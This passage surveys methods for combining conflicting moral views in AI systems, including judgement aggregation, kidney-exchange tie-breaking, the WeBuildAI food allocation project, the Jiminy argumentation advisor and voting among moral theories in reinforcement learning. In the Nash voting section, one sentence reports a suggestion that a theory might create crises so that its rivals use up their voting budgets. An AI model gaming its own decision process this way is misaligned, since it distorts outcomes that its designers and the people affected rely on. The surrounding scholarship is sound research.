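Similar choices arise in judgement aggregation, which combines yes-or-no judgements on connected issues, such as the leave requests on the hospital ward. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies two egalitarian requirements. Both measure each person's dissatisfaction by the number of issues on which the outcome differs from their judgement. *Maximin* minimises the dissatisfaction of the least satisfied person, while *equity* minimises the gap between the most and least satisfied people.

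Maximin and equity can conflict. Suppose a committee of two is considering six proposals. Ines wants only the first and second, and Jon wants only the third and fourth. The committee's rules allow four outcomes: Ines's package, Jon's package, the second proposal alone, or all six proposals. Accepting the second alone differs from Ines's judgement on one proposal and from Jon's on three. Accepting all six differs from each of their judgements on four. Maximin selects the second proposal alone. Equity selects all six because the gap between Ines and Jon is then zero, although both would prefer the second alone.

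Botan and colleagues describe a situation in which equity makes sense, even though that result looks perverse. A kindergarten teacher might buy toys that none of the children really likes, because toys that delighted only some of them would make the others envious.

Both requirements also conflict with majority rule. If 98 people who agreed with Ines joined the committee, her package would win a majority vote, but the maximin and equity outcomes would stay the same.

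Neither requirement prevents strategic lying. Suppose the committee may accept no proposals, the first two, the first three or all six. Jon now wants none, and Ines wants the first three. If both are honest, maximin and equity each select the first two. If Ines claims to want all six, they both select the first three, as she wanted. Botan and colleagues prove that maximin does stop people from gaining by staying away or by reporting the opposite of their judgement on every issue. Equity doesn't prevent either. Outcomes under both are hard to compute when there are many issues.

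Maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a society with unequal shares should give priority to those who benefit least. This is different from protecting the person whose opinion is furthest from the group's, because that person may be well off and may believe that other people deserve less.

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) applies the principle to well-being instead of opinions. In its simulation, four agents gather berries, eat them or throw them to one another. In one version, each agent has its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. The agents learn by trial and error from rewards. A Rawlsian agent gets an extra reward of 0.4 when it raises the lowest well-being in the group, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers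 reduced its rewards for finding and eating berries.

The Rawlsian agents more often developed norms of sharing, such as throwing berries when they were healthy and a neighbour was doing badly. In the version with separate plots, the worst-off agent's well-being averaged 10.82, compared with 7.18 among agents without the extra reward. Total well-being was also higher, at 59.80 compared with 51.50, and inequality was half as large. The difference in the fewest berries any agent ate was not statistically significant, and the groups survived only slightly longer.

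Helping the worst-off did not reduce the total here, but the rise in the minimum is not surprising, because the researchers had rewarded the agents for raising it. The researchers also didn't compare these agents with ones rewarded for raising the total, which might have learned to share too. And the agents had no moral disagreement to resolve, because the simulation measured everyone's well-being the same way.

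The *Nash product* multiplies people's utilities, so it reflects both the total and how the worst-off fare. Suppose one option gives two people 9 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. The first has the higher sum (10 against 9), but the second has the higher product (20 against 9). *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares the sum and the product with people's judgements of the best compromise. When both rules favoured the same option, people largely agreed with them, while the language model GPT-4 agreed less often.

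### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some of these trade-offs are unavoidable. His theorem covers rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions: if everyone prefers *a* to *b*, the group does too; the group's ranking of *a* and *b* depends only on how individuals rank those two; and there is no dictator whose preferences always prevail. The Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why removing losing options could change its winner. Averaging preference vectors avoids the theorem because it uses scores instead of rankings alone, but it has to assume that a point on one person's scale is worth the same as a point on another's. People's choices between pairs of outcomes can't establish that.

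Feffer and colleagues cite Richard Zeckhauser's 1973 proof that no voting system based on self-interested ballots can guarantee an outcome that is both non-dictatorial and Pareto-optimal (no alternative would be better for someone and worse for nobody). They conclude that better voting rules alone won't reconcile conflicting values, and that people also need ways to debate those values.

### More than one agreement

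All these methods produce a single result for everybody. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, instead let people form several groups, each with its own agreement. Each participant states a value system and a limit on how far an agreement may depart from it. A program links participants with similar views, moves linked participants towards a shared position, and breaks any link that would take someone past their limit.

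Suppose each of the old woman's five relatives would accept a change of up to 0.35. The three who answered 0.1 would agree at once. The two who answered 0.6 and 0.9 could settle on a figure between their answers, but both are too far from the other three to join them.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on data from a European values survey and a public consultation, and report substantially higher individual utilities than with existing methods. Much of this gain is expected, because they measure utility by how close an agreement is to a person's own value system, and people can usually find a closer match among several agreements than in a single one.

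Separate agreements would work well for care robots in different homes, where each robot could follow a different agreement. But the old woman has only one robot, so her relatives would still have to choose between their two agreements.

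## Whose moral judgements should count, and how far should they decide?

Every method for combining moral views takes the voters as given, so somebody has to choose them first. Five relatives rated how much weight the care robot should give the old woman's privacy, but nobody asked the woman or her nurse. Somebody also has to decide how much power the voters get. These choices were very different in two systems for sharing out scarce goods, one for kidneys and one for surplus food.

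### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. If Ada's donor can give to Bo and Bo's donor can give to Ada, the two pairs can swap. Exchanges usually limit these swaps, called cycles, to two, three or four pairs. Surgeons have to perform all the transplants in a cycle at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Finding the best set of cycles is too complex to do by hand, so exchanges in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom use algorithms.

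If a kidney exchange aims for as many transplants as possible, several solutions can tie. Suppose one patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but one of the type B patients has to wait. The standard algorithm may pick either, depending on details of the software. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's moral judgements to make this choice.

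They first asked 100 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which features of patients an allocation policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not. Age had 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, but it had an advantage because the instructions gave it as an example. Health-related behaviour had 53 in favour and 5 against, general health had 44 and 9, and having dependants had 18 and 5. The researchers kept only the top three.

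Another 289 workers then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Every worker judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting patient types.

| Type of patient | How often workers chose this type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1 |
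| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. If two types have scores *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ, the probability that a worker chooses the first is

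P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ ÷ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

For the top two types, this is 1 ÷ 1.236, or about 81%.

The adapted algorithm runs twice. The first run ignores the types and finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second run considers only solutions with that many transplants and picks the one with the highest total score. A favoured patient can therefore never take the place of two others. Freedman and colleagues limited the scores to breaking ties because they had not asked anyone to choose between different numbers of patients.

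Using people's opinions only to break ties still had a large effect in simulations of five years of kidney matching. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of pairs of every type. The adapted algorithm matched the same share overall, but it matched patients of the most favoured type nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The opinions of 289 people could therefore largely determine these patients' chance of getting a kidney.

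### What the scores do not measure

A healthy young light drinker scores more than four times as high as the same person with cancer in remission. Freedman and colleagues accept that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues raised much the same objection. A high score means only that few workers would choose someone else. If every worker thought one patient only slightly more deserving, that patient would win every comparison and have an enormous score.

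To test how much the size of the scores matters, Freedman and colleagues replaced them with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The simulated matches hardly changed, so most of the effect came from the ranking. But the size of the scores can still decide a particular case. Suppose one solution saves a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, while another saves patients of the second and third types. The original scores favour the first solution by 1.003 to 0.339, but the even weights favour the second by 1.997 to 1.993.

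The ranking also leaves out people's reasons. The workers gave heavy drinkers lower priority, perhaps because they expected drinking to damage the new kidney or because they blamed the patients for damaging the old one. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports both kinds of reason from its 20 interviews about kidney allocation. The difference matters because doctors can check a prediction about the new kidney, but blame is a moral claim, and a hospital might refuse to act on it.

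Freedman and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and don't recommend using their weights on real patients. They say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, and that whoever judges the cases should have expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. But current practice isn't neutral either. They say that committees usually set the priorities in real exchanges, often in an opaque and improvised way.

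### Giving the vote to the people affected

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues gave the vote to people the results would affect. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that can use it. Sending a donation to the nearest organisation saves the volunteer time, but one further away may need the food more.

Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff took part, and each participant built a computer model of how they thought the service should allocate donations. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The system then gives its recommendations, with explanations, to the staff who make the decision.

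A made-up example shows how much the choice of voters can matter. A bakery has spare bread that could go to a nearby pantry, a school that has had no donations for a month, or a distant shelter in the poorest part of town.

| Whose model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| Volunteer | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| Recipient organisation | Shelter | School | Pantry |
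| Staff member | School | Shelter | Pantry |

With two points for a first place and one for a second, the school wins with five points to the pantry's four and the shelter's three. The pantry would win if only the donor and the volunteer voted, and the shelter would win if only the recipient organisation did.

Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident their models represented their beliefs. They trusted the resulting algorithm, considered it fair, and became more sympathetic to the organisation. They also learned more about algorithms by building the models, and the process exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation's managers made decisions. When the researchers tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently.

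These results are encouraging, but a test on old records can't show how donors and drivers would have responded to the algorithm's choices. People who helped build a system may trust it more than others do, so the participants' approval doesn't show that everyone else the service affects would accept it. Lee and colleagues also found that the way people build their models may influence the beliefs they express.

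### Do people give the same answer twice?

The workers Freedman and colleagues surveyed judged each pair of patients once. They took seven minutes on average to finish the survey, and the fastest took a minute and a half, or about three seconds per pair. Such judgements are a sound basis for a policy only if people would give roughly the same answers again.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people's answers. Every session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs appeared twice in each session. The researchers changed the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

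Three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and people gave their usual answer to these more than 99% of the time. For the three controversial pairs, they did so between 86% and 88% of the time. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, will contradict herself about 24% of the time when asked twice. Only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time.

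People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. They changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal priority. This makes their views harder to model, because close cases show most precisely how a person trades one feature against another, but a single answer is least reliable in those cases.

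Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions of two models of the same person matched on about 80% of pairs, compared with about 73% for models of different people. This small difference makes people look less consistent than they are. Models trained on different sessions of a perfectly consistent artificial decision-maker matched only 89% of the time, and the models of different people had an advantage because each used all of a person's sessions instead of just one. Still, the gap between 80% and 89% suggests that people's way of deciding did change between sessions.

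In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They changed their answers least when nearly every feature favoured the same patient.

The researchers also tested how well AI models could predict each person's choices. They measured the stability of each person's repeated answers and of the models fitted to each session, then compared people below the median on both measures with people above it on both. When each person had their own model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. In three of the four tests, predictions for that group also got worse as more time passed after training.

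The 404 people who kept returning were a minority of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest. Both studies lasted only days or weeks and asked members of the public about imaginary patients, so they don't show how much a surgeon's views change over a career.

### Which change of mind should count?

Averaging cancels out random wavering, much as it does careless clicks. Such instability probably wouldn't reverse a ranking in which workers chose one type of patient 94% of the time and another 6%. It matters more when opinion is evenly divided. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial cases, 53% of all choices favoured one patient, a margin too narrow to trust when people departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time. Instability also matters more for a system like the one at 412 Food Rescue, where each model has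 to represent a particular person.

Changes are harder to deal with when many people make them in the same direction. Keswani and colleagues found that about half of their participants tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired and stopped reading carefully, in which case a designer should trust their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

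The interviews show why it helps to ask people for their reasons. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their answers. One first dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then decided that it partly reflected the patient's quality of life. Six of the 20 were unsure of some of their judgements, and some of them wanted more information about the patients. A program that recorded only these participants' first answers would have treated their views as settled.

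Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of following a computer's answer without feeling guilty. That relief is understandable, but it is also a reason for caution, because people who feel no responsibility for a decision have less reason to question it.

### The choices that come before a vote

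Seth Baum (2020; not the Baum of the hospital-robot argument) questions the idea of having AI follow society's moral views. He argues that society has no single view for a machine to follow, so designers have to construct one by deciding whose views to include (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). These are ethical choices that designers have to make before anyone votes.

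The kidney and food systems differ on all three, as well as in how much power they give the result.

| Choice | Freedman and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Online workers with no known stake | Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff |
| Measurement | 28 choices between imaginary patients | A model that each participant builds |
| Aggregation | One score for each type of patient | Borda count |
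| Power | Breaks ties | Recommends a recipient to staff |

A vote can't settle whose judgements should count, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote. For instance, it isn't obvious whether healthy people should have a say in who gets a kidney. They have no immediate stake, which makes them less biased but also less informed about life on dialysis.

In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum warns that people could manipulate the values a system aggregates, and could even try to change the make-up of society through fertility policy or genocide. He argues that society needs ethics to distinguish good manipulations from bad ones, and governance to act on the distinction. Aggregation can't do this alone, because a successful manipulation would change its result. He also raises the possibility of basing AI ethics on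 something other than social choice.

Baum argues convincingly that a vote does not let designers stay neutral. The argument is weaker as a case for handing the decision to experts, because a committee of ethicists also needs rules about who belongs, how members state their views and what happens when they disagree.

### Does a popular answer have to be right?

Even if everyone agreed on the voters and the voting rule, a survey would show only what people prefer. Concluding that a machine ought to act on those preferences requires a further moral premise. "Do what most people prefer" is a poor premise if most people prefer something unjust. Boerstler and colleagues cite Rogowski and John, who argue that the usual ways of aggregating preferences about healthcare may not lead to equitable or socially valuable results.

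Freedman and colleagues recognise that people often show racial and gender biases that they themselves reject, so they asked which features were acceptable before asking anyone to choose between patients. Most people rejected the use of race, and the algorithm never had access to it. This protects against biases that people reject but not ones they endorse. If most of the first 100 workers had approved of using race, the same procedure would have allowed it.

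Part of the dispute comes from treating two tasks as one. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which machine ethics typically uses to combine values and deal with uncertainty about the facts, from social aggregation, which researchers tend to use when people's values differ. For example, a hospital faces a moral question when it works out how much a patient's age should count against time on the waiting list, and a social question when it has to decide what to do if its staff disagree about age. A vote is a more natural way to answer the social question than the moral one.

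People can defend asking the public without claiming that a vote makes an answer right. They can cite Freedman and colleagues' observation that ethicists themselves support a wide variety of moral theories and that it is hard to justify programming a machine with just one. They can also appeal to Awad and colleagues' point about public acceptance.

Lee and colleagues base their case on legitimacy. They consider a policy legitimate when the people it governs have good reason to support it, and they think helping to design it can help give people such a reason. They also argue that people know their own needs best. As a warning, they cite software that planned school start times in Boston. Its developers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other values and constraints that mattered to the community, and the city dropped the plan after protests. *The Right to AI* (2025) also supports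 participation, citing evidence that people trust AI tools more when they understand how and why the tools use certain data. But it warns that people may tire of being consulted if their input changes nothing.

The argument from legitimacy supports Lee and colleagues' choice of voters much better than Freedman and colleagues'. A recipient organisation that helped to design the food algorithm has a reason to accept a decision that goes against its interests. A kidney patient has no such reason to accept a decision based on the preferences of online workers, except perhaps that the workers had nothing to gain.

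The Boston case also shows that legitimacy and justice can conflict. Families had reason to object to a timetable that ignored their constraints, but some may have been defending an advantage over other people's children. Someone who puts legitimacy first would go back and negotiate with all the families, while someone who puts justice first might negotiate about the timetable but would not negotiate about whether to reduce the racial disparities.

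### A rule that overrides the vote

Germany has put one such limit into law. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. When an accident is unavoidable, the rules prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Human life takes priority over animals and property.

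The commission's rules match the preference for sparing humans over pets, leave some room for sparing more people, and rule out favouring the young. These are the three strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data.

The commission's rules were only recommendations, but a 2021 German law on autonomous driving made the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics binding. It requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not use those characteristics to choose between them. This is a hard constraint, so it would apply even if 99% of drivers wanted the car to spare the child.

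The law may not be as far from public opinion as this suggests. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment of young and old when given that option. The German public also had a say in the law through elected representatives, who voted on a general rule, so the conflict is partly between two ways of consulting the public.

The principle is harder to apply to kidneys. A ban on personal features would remove age, and probably general health, from Freedman and colleagues' scores. Yet most of the 20 people interviewed about kidney allocation thought age was relevant, mainly because a younger patient could expect to benefit for longer. American kidney policy already takes some account of age. A child in front of a car also has more years to lose than an old man, so anyone who supports both the German law and the American policy needs to explain why those years should count in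 allocating a kidney but not in a crash.

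## What should an agent do when stakeholders or moral theories conflict?

German law settles one moral question for cars in advance. On most other questions, a machine has only its stakeholders' conflicting views to go on, and counting their votes can produce contradictory verdicts.

Suppose a smart speaker in someone's home records a man who seems to be planning an attack. The manufacturer, the user and a lawyer for the authorities all agree that the speaker should report him if and only if the threat is serious and the law allows it to share the recording.

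| | Is the threat serious? | Is sharing lawful? | Should it report him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | yes | yes | yes |
| User | yes | no | no |
| Lawyer | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. It is related to the vote that emptied the hospital ward. The agreed rule requires at least one of three alternatives (the threat isn't serious, sharing is unlawful, or the speaker reports the man), but Grandi's condition allows only two.

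The group could vote on the premises and draw the conclusion from them, but the speaker would then report the man even though two of the three object. If the group instead voted only on the conclusion, the speaker would stay silent but could not give a reason, because a majority rejects each possible reason for silence.

An agent can also compare the stakeholders' reasons. The user and the lawyer disagree about a point of law, which the lawyer probably understands better. If the user accepts the lawyer's reading, he has to accept reporting too, and the group would then favour it by two to one. A vote can't take this into account, because the lawyer's opinion about the law counts as one of three equal votes.

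### The Jiminy advisor

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) describe a program that combines reasons in this way. They reject both majority rule and always putting the law, the manufacturer or the user first.

The program can't consult stakeholders every time a speaker detects something, so each stakeholder supplies norms in advance. Some norms create obligations, some grant permissions that serve as exceptions, and some define what counts as what. The program applies the norms to the facts to build arguments. One argument attacks another when their conclusions are incompatible. The program then looks for positions, which are sets of arguments that don't attack one another and that together counterattack every outside argument that attacks them. It keeps only the positions it can't enlarge without breaking these conditions.

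In the paper's main example, a company registered in Norway makes a smart speaker that collects its users' data and has detected a grave threat to society. The stakeholders supply these norms:

- The law requires the speaker to comply with the law. It also requires anyone doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.
- The user wants a device that collects data to protect privacy, and a device that learns of a grave threat to report it.
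- The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when there is a grave threat. It also supplies a definition, that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

Liao and colleagues stipulate which conclusions conflict. Protecting privacy and complying with the law attack each other, as do protecting privacy and collecting data without permission. Collecting data also attacks complying with the law, and protecting privacy attacks reporting the threat, but not vice versa.

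| What the program considers | Positions that survive |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder's arguments separately | Comply with the law (law); protect privacy (user); collect data (manufacturer) |
| All the arguments together | Collect data and report; or protect privacy |
| Arguments that mix different stakeholders' norms | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report; or collect data and report; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
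| The same arguments, with priorities among stakeholders | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report |

When the program considers each stakeholder separately, the user's two norms already conflict, and the privacy norm prevails because the reporting norm can't attack it in return. The three stakeholders' recommendations then conflict.

Combining all the arguments rules out compliance with the law, because nothing defends it against the argument for collecting data. It also restores reporting, because the argument for collecting data defends reporting by attacking the argument for privacy.

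Next, the program lets a single argument use several stakeholders' norms. The manufacturer's definition establishes that the company does business in Norway, and the law's norm requires the speaker to comply with the GDPR. Neither stakeholder could build this argument alone. It counters the manufacturer's own argument for collecting data without permission, which makes compliance with the law defensible again. But pooling the norms has made the disagreement worse, because three positions now survive instead of two.

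The program ranks the stakeholders only at this point, using its own rules. The law takes priority over the manufacturer when a device collects data. The law also takes priority over the user when there is a grave threat, and the user takes priority otherwise. These priorities remove or reverse the attacks on the law's arguments, and the only position left is that the speaker should obey the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat.

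In a variation, the program reaches a decision without ranking anyone. Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission for companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. Permissions override obligations in their system, so once the manufacturer's definition activates this permission, it defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data. The speaker should then obey the law and report the threat.

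Because the program records which argument defeated which, it can explain its advice. For example, it could tell the user that it didn't protect his privacy because doing so conflicted with the law, which takes priority when there is a grave threat. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also describes this as an advantage, since arguments give people a sense of what caused a decision.

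This kind of explanation shows how the program reached its result, but the result still depends on what people wrote into the program. The example treats obeying the law and protecting privacy as incompatible, although the GDPR is itself a privacy law. If the designers had encoded that conflict differently, another position might have survived. Liao and colleagues support their design with proofs and worked examples but haven't tested it on real stakeholders.

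### Which of these agreements are consensus?

Liao and colleagues call all of these results moral agreements, but by Zanetti's definitions only some count as consensus. Another of their examples, in which a building detects smoke in a hospital, is a consensus because every stakeholder's norms recommend sounding the alarm.

After the program decides what the speaker should do, the user's norms still call for privacy and the manufacturer's still call for collecting data. The decision is a compromise if both accept it, perhaps because they approved the priorities behind it before the speaker went on sale. If they learn of the priorities only afterwards and object, the program has overruled them.

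The variation is harder to classify. A user who meant "protect my privacy unless the law makes an exception" could sincerely agree with the outcome, but one who thinks the law is too lax could at most accept it as a compromise. The program treats both users alike because it has their norms but no information about how they would respond to losing.

Who sets the priorities therefore matters. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes an earlier version of the system that ranks values instead of stakeholders. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The law's norms support calling the police, while those of the parents and the manufacturer oppose it. The teenager argues that medical use wouldn't count as illegal, but an observation that the smoking is recreational defeats this argument.

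The two remaining options are to call the police or not to call them. Calling promotes legality and health, while not calling promotes responsibility, privacy, autonomy, service to customers and health. The designers rank legality highest and health lowest, but they still need a way to compare sets of values. Under what the paper calls the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value ranked at least as high. Legality ranks above every other value, so the house calls the police. Under the elitist principle, one set is at least as good as another if each of its values ranks at least as high as some value in the other set. Both sets contain health, the lowest-ranked value, so the two options tie. Whether the house calls the police therefore depends on which principle it uses, which few parents would expect.

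The 2023 paper suggests that stakeholders in sensitive cases could agree to stop at the earliest step that resolves the conflict, so that the program ranks the stakeholders only if the earlier steps fail. It also warns that the number of possible positions can grow exponentially from one step to the next. A self-driving car might therefore have to act on the best advice it has when time runs out.

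### Rewriting the rules

Sometimes stakeholders' rules clash only because somebody left out an exception. Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, designed an algorithm that adds the missing exceptions. ("Horn expressions" are sets of simple if-then rules.)

In one example, a police robot finds a child smoking in a supermarket where smoking is forbidden. One stakeholder's rule is to call the police about any illegal activity. Another's is to call the parents if a child is responsible. Everyone agrees the robot shouldn't call both. The algorithm follows the legal principle that a specific rule overrides a general one, so it narrows the first rule to illegal activity by adults and leaves the second unchanged.

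A set of rules counts as common ground only if it never recommends incompatible actions and leaves everyone's rules unchanged when they were already compatible. Every rule in it must come from some stakeholder's rule, and every stakeholder's rule must survive, at least in a weaker form. The algorithm also may not resolve the dispute by adding irrelevant exceptions, such as having the robot call the police only when its battery is low.

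Ozaki and colleagues prove that if the rules contain no redundancies, circular chains or direct conflicts, common ground always exists and their algorithm finds it efficiently. If one stakeholder wants the police called about every illegal activity and another wants the parents called about every illegal activity, neither rule is more specific, so the algorithm has no exception to add.

The method assumes that stakeholders would accept exceptions they didn't state. The new rules can be a consensus if the first stakeholder forgot about children, but if she believes the police should hear about every offence, the algorithm has replaced her view with a weaker one. The method also favours whoever writes the more specific rule, even if the general rule is better.

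### One agent, two moral theories

A single agent can face a similar conflict if it is unsure which moral theory is correct, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. Learning more facts about the case may not remove this uncertainty. The agent can instead give each theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly it believes the theory.

Suppose the care robot has a credence of 0.6 in theory A, which puts the old woman's health first, and 0.4 in theory B, which puts her right to refuse treatment first. It can ring the nurse against her wishes (X), encourage her to ring the nurse herself (Y), or leave her alone (Z).

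| Option | Value under theory A (0.6) | Value under theory B (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Y | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 4 |

One rule is to follow the most probable theory, which here selects X. The rule is simple and never requires the robot to compare one theory's values with another's. But it ignores how much is at stake. Under theory A, X is only slightly better than Y, while under theory B it is far worse. The rule also depends on how the designer counts theories. If the designer split theory A into two versions with a credence of 0.3 each, theory B would become the most probable and the robot would choose Z, even though it still had a credence of 0.6 that X was best.

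Majority voting avoids the second problem. If each theory has votes in proportion to its credence, X gets 60% of them however the designer divides theory A. But X still wins, even though Y is nearly the best option under both theories. Even the Borda count selects X, with 1.2 points to 1.0 for Y and 0.8 for Z, because a ranking doesn't show the size of the gap between first and second place.

Maximising expected moral value takes the size of the gaps into account. It works like expected utility, with credences in theories instead of probabilities of outcomes:

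expected value = *C*₁ × *W*₁ + *C*₂ × *W*₂ + …

Each *C* is the credence in a theory, and each *W* is the value that theory gives the option. For Y, the sum is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9, so the robot chooses Y.

Bargaining can also lead to Y. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate. Under majority rule, theory A's delegates would have no reason to negotiate, because they could pass X without help. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. Without a deal, they would expect a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Z. That gamble is worth 6 to theory A and 4 to theory B, each on its own scale. Y is worth 9 to each, so both gain by agreeing on it.

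### Do moral theories share a scale?

The main objection to expected value is that a point on one scale may not be worth the same as a point on another, which was also a problem with averaging people's preference vectors. If the designer multiplied all of theory B's values by 100, the theory would still rank the options in the same order with the same relative gaps. But the expected values would change to 6 for X, 365.4 for Y and 400 for Z, and the robot would leave the old woman alone.

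Sometimes the exact exchange rate doesn't matter. In this example, Y has the highest expected value as long as one theory B point is worth between about 0.17 and 13.5 theory A points. A designer who is sure only that the two theories' points are worth roughly the same can still recommend Y. This doesn't help if there is no meaningful exchange rate, or if a theory only ranks options.

Bargaining partly avoids the problem, because each side judges a deal on its own scale. If theory B's values were multiplied by 100, Y would be worth 900 on B's scale and no deal would be worth 400, so Y would still rank higher. But somebody has to decide what happens if the talks fail, and that decision affects which side has to concede more when several deals are possible.

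Another reply is to rescale the theories so that each has the same variance, a measure of how widely its values are spread. Some philosophers argue that this treats the theories fairly. In the example, it selects Y however large theory B's original numbers are. But if Z is unavailable, the gap between X and Y is one point on theory A and nine points on theory B. Rescaling makes these gaps equal, so the robot chooses X because theory A has the higher credence. The choice between X and Y therefore depends on whether Z is available, even though the robot would never choose Z. Rescaling also turns theory A's slight preference into a strong one.

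### Theories that vote in a learning agent

Most philosophical proposals concern a single choice, but a robot makes many small choices that each affect the choices it faces later. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapted the proposals to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They first use expected value to combine any theories that share a scale. They then hold a vote among the remaining theories, in which each theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of its numbers.

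In their first method, *Nash voting*, every theory gets the same budget to spend over a series of decisions. At each step, it can spend part of the budget voting for or against actions, and the program multiplies these votes by the credence assigned to that theory. The action with the highest total wins. The program learns a voting strategy for each theory that serves the theory's values, given how the others vote.

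The budget can protect a less probable theory. Suppose there are two decisions, and theory A has votes worth 0.6 in total while theory B has votes worth 0.4. If A splits its votes equally, B can spend its whole budget on the decision that matters more to it and win that one by 0.4 to 0.3. A cannot be sure of winning both decisions, because it would need more than 0.4 on each. If A moved votes to the decision B was contesting, B could switch to the other. That helps explain why Ecoffet and Lehman often had difficulty getting the strategies to settle.

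Nash voting has two other flaws. When there is only one choice to make, a theory has no reason to save its budget, so it votes equally hard on trivial and serious matters. Nash voting also never selects a compromise that is no theory's first choice. In the example with the old woman, theory A would spend everything on X, and theory B couldn't stop it. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest, though they did not test this, that a theory might create crises for its rivals to make them use up their budgets.

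Their other method, *variance voting*, calculates the votes from each theory's values, which rules out exaggerated votes. The program rescales each theory's values using their variance, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. This preserves the difference between decisions that matter little under a theory and those that matter a great deal. The method can select compromises such as Y, but adding an irrelevant option can still change its choice.

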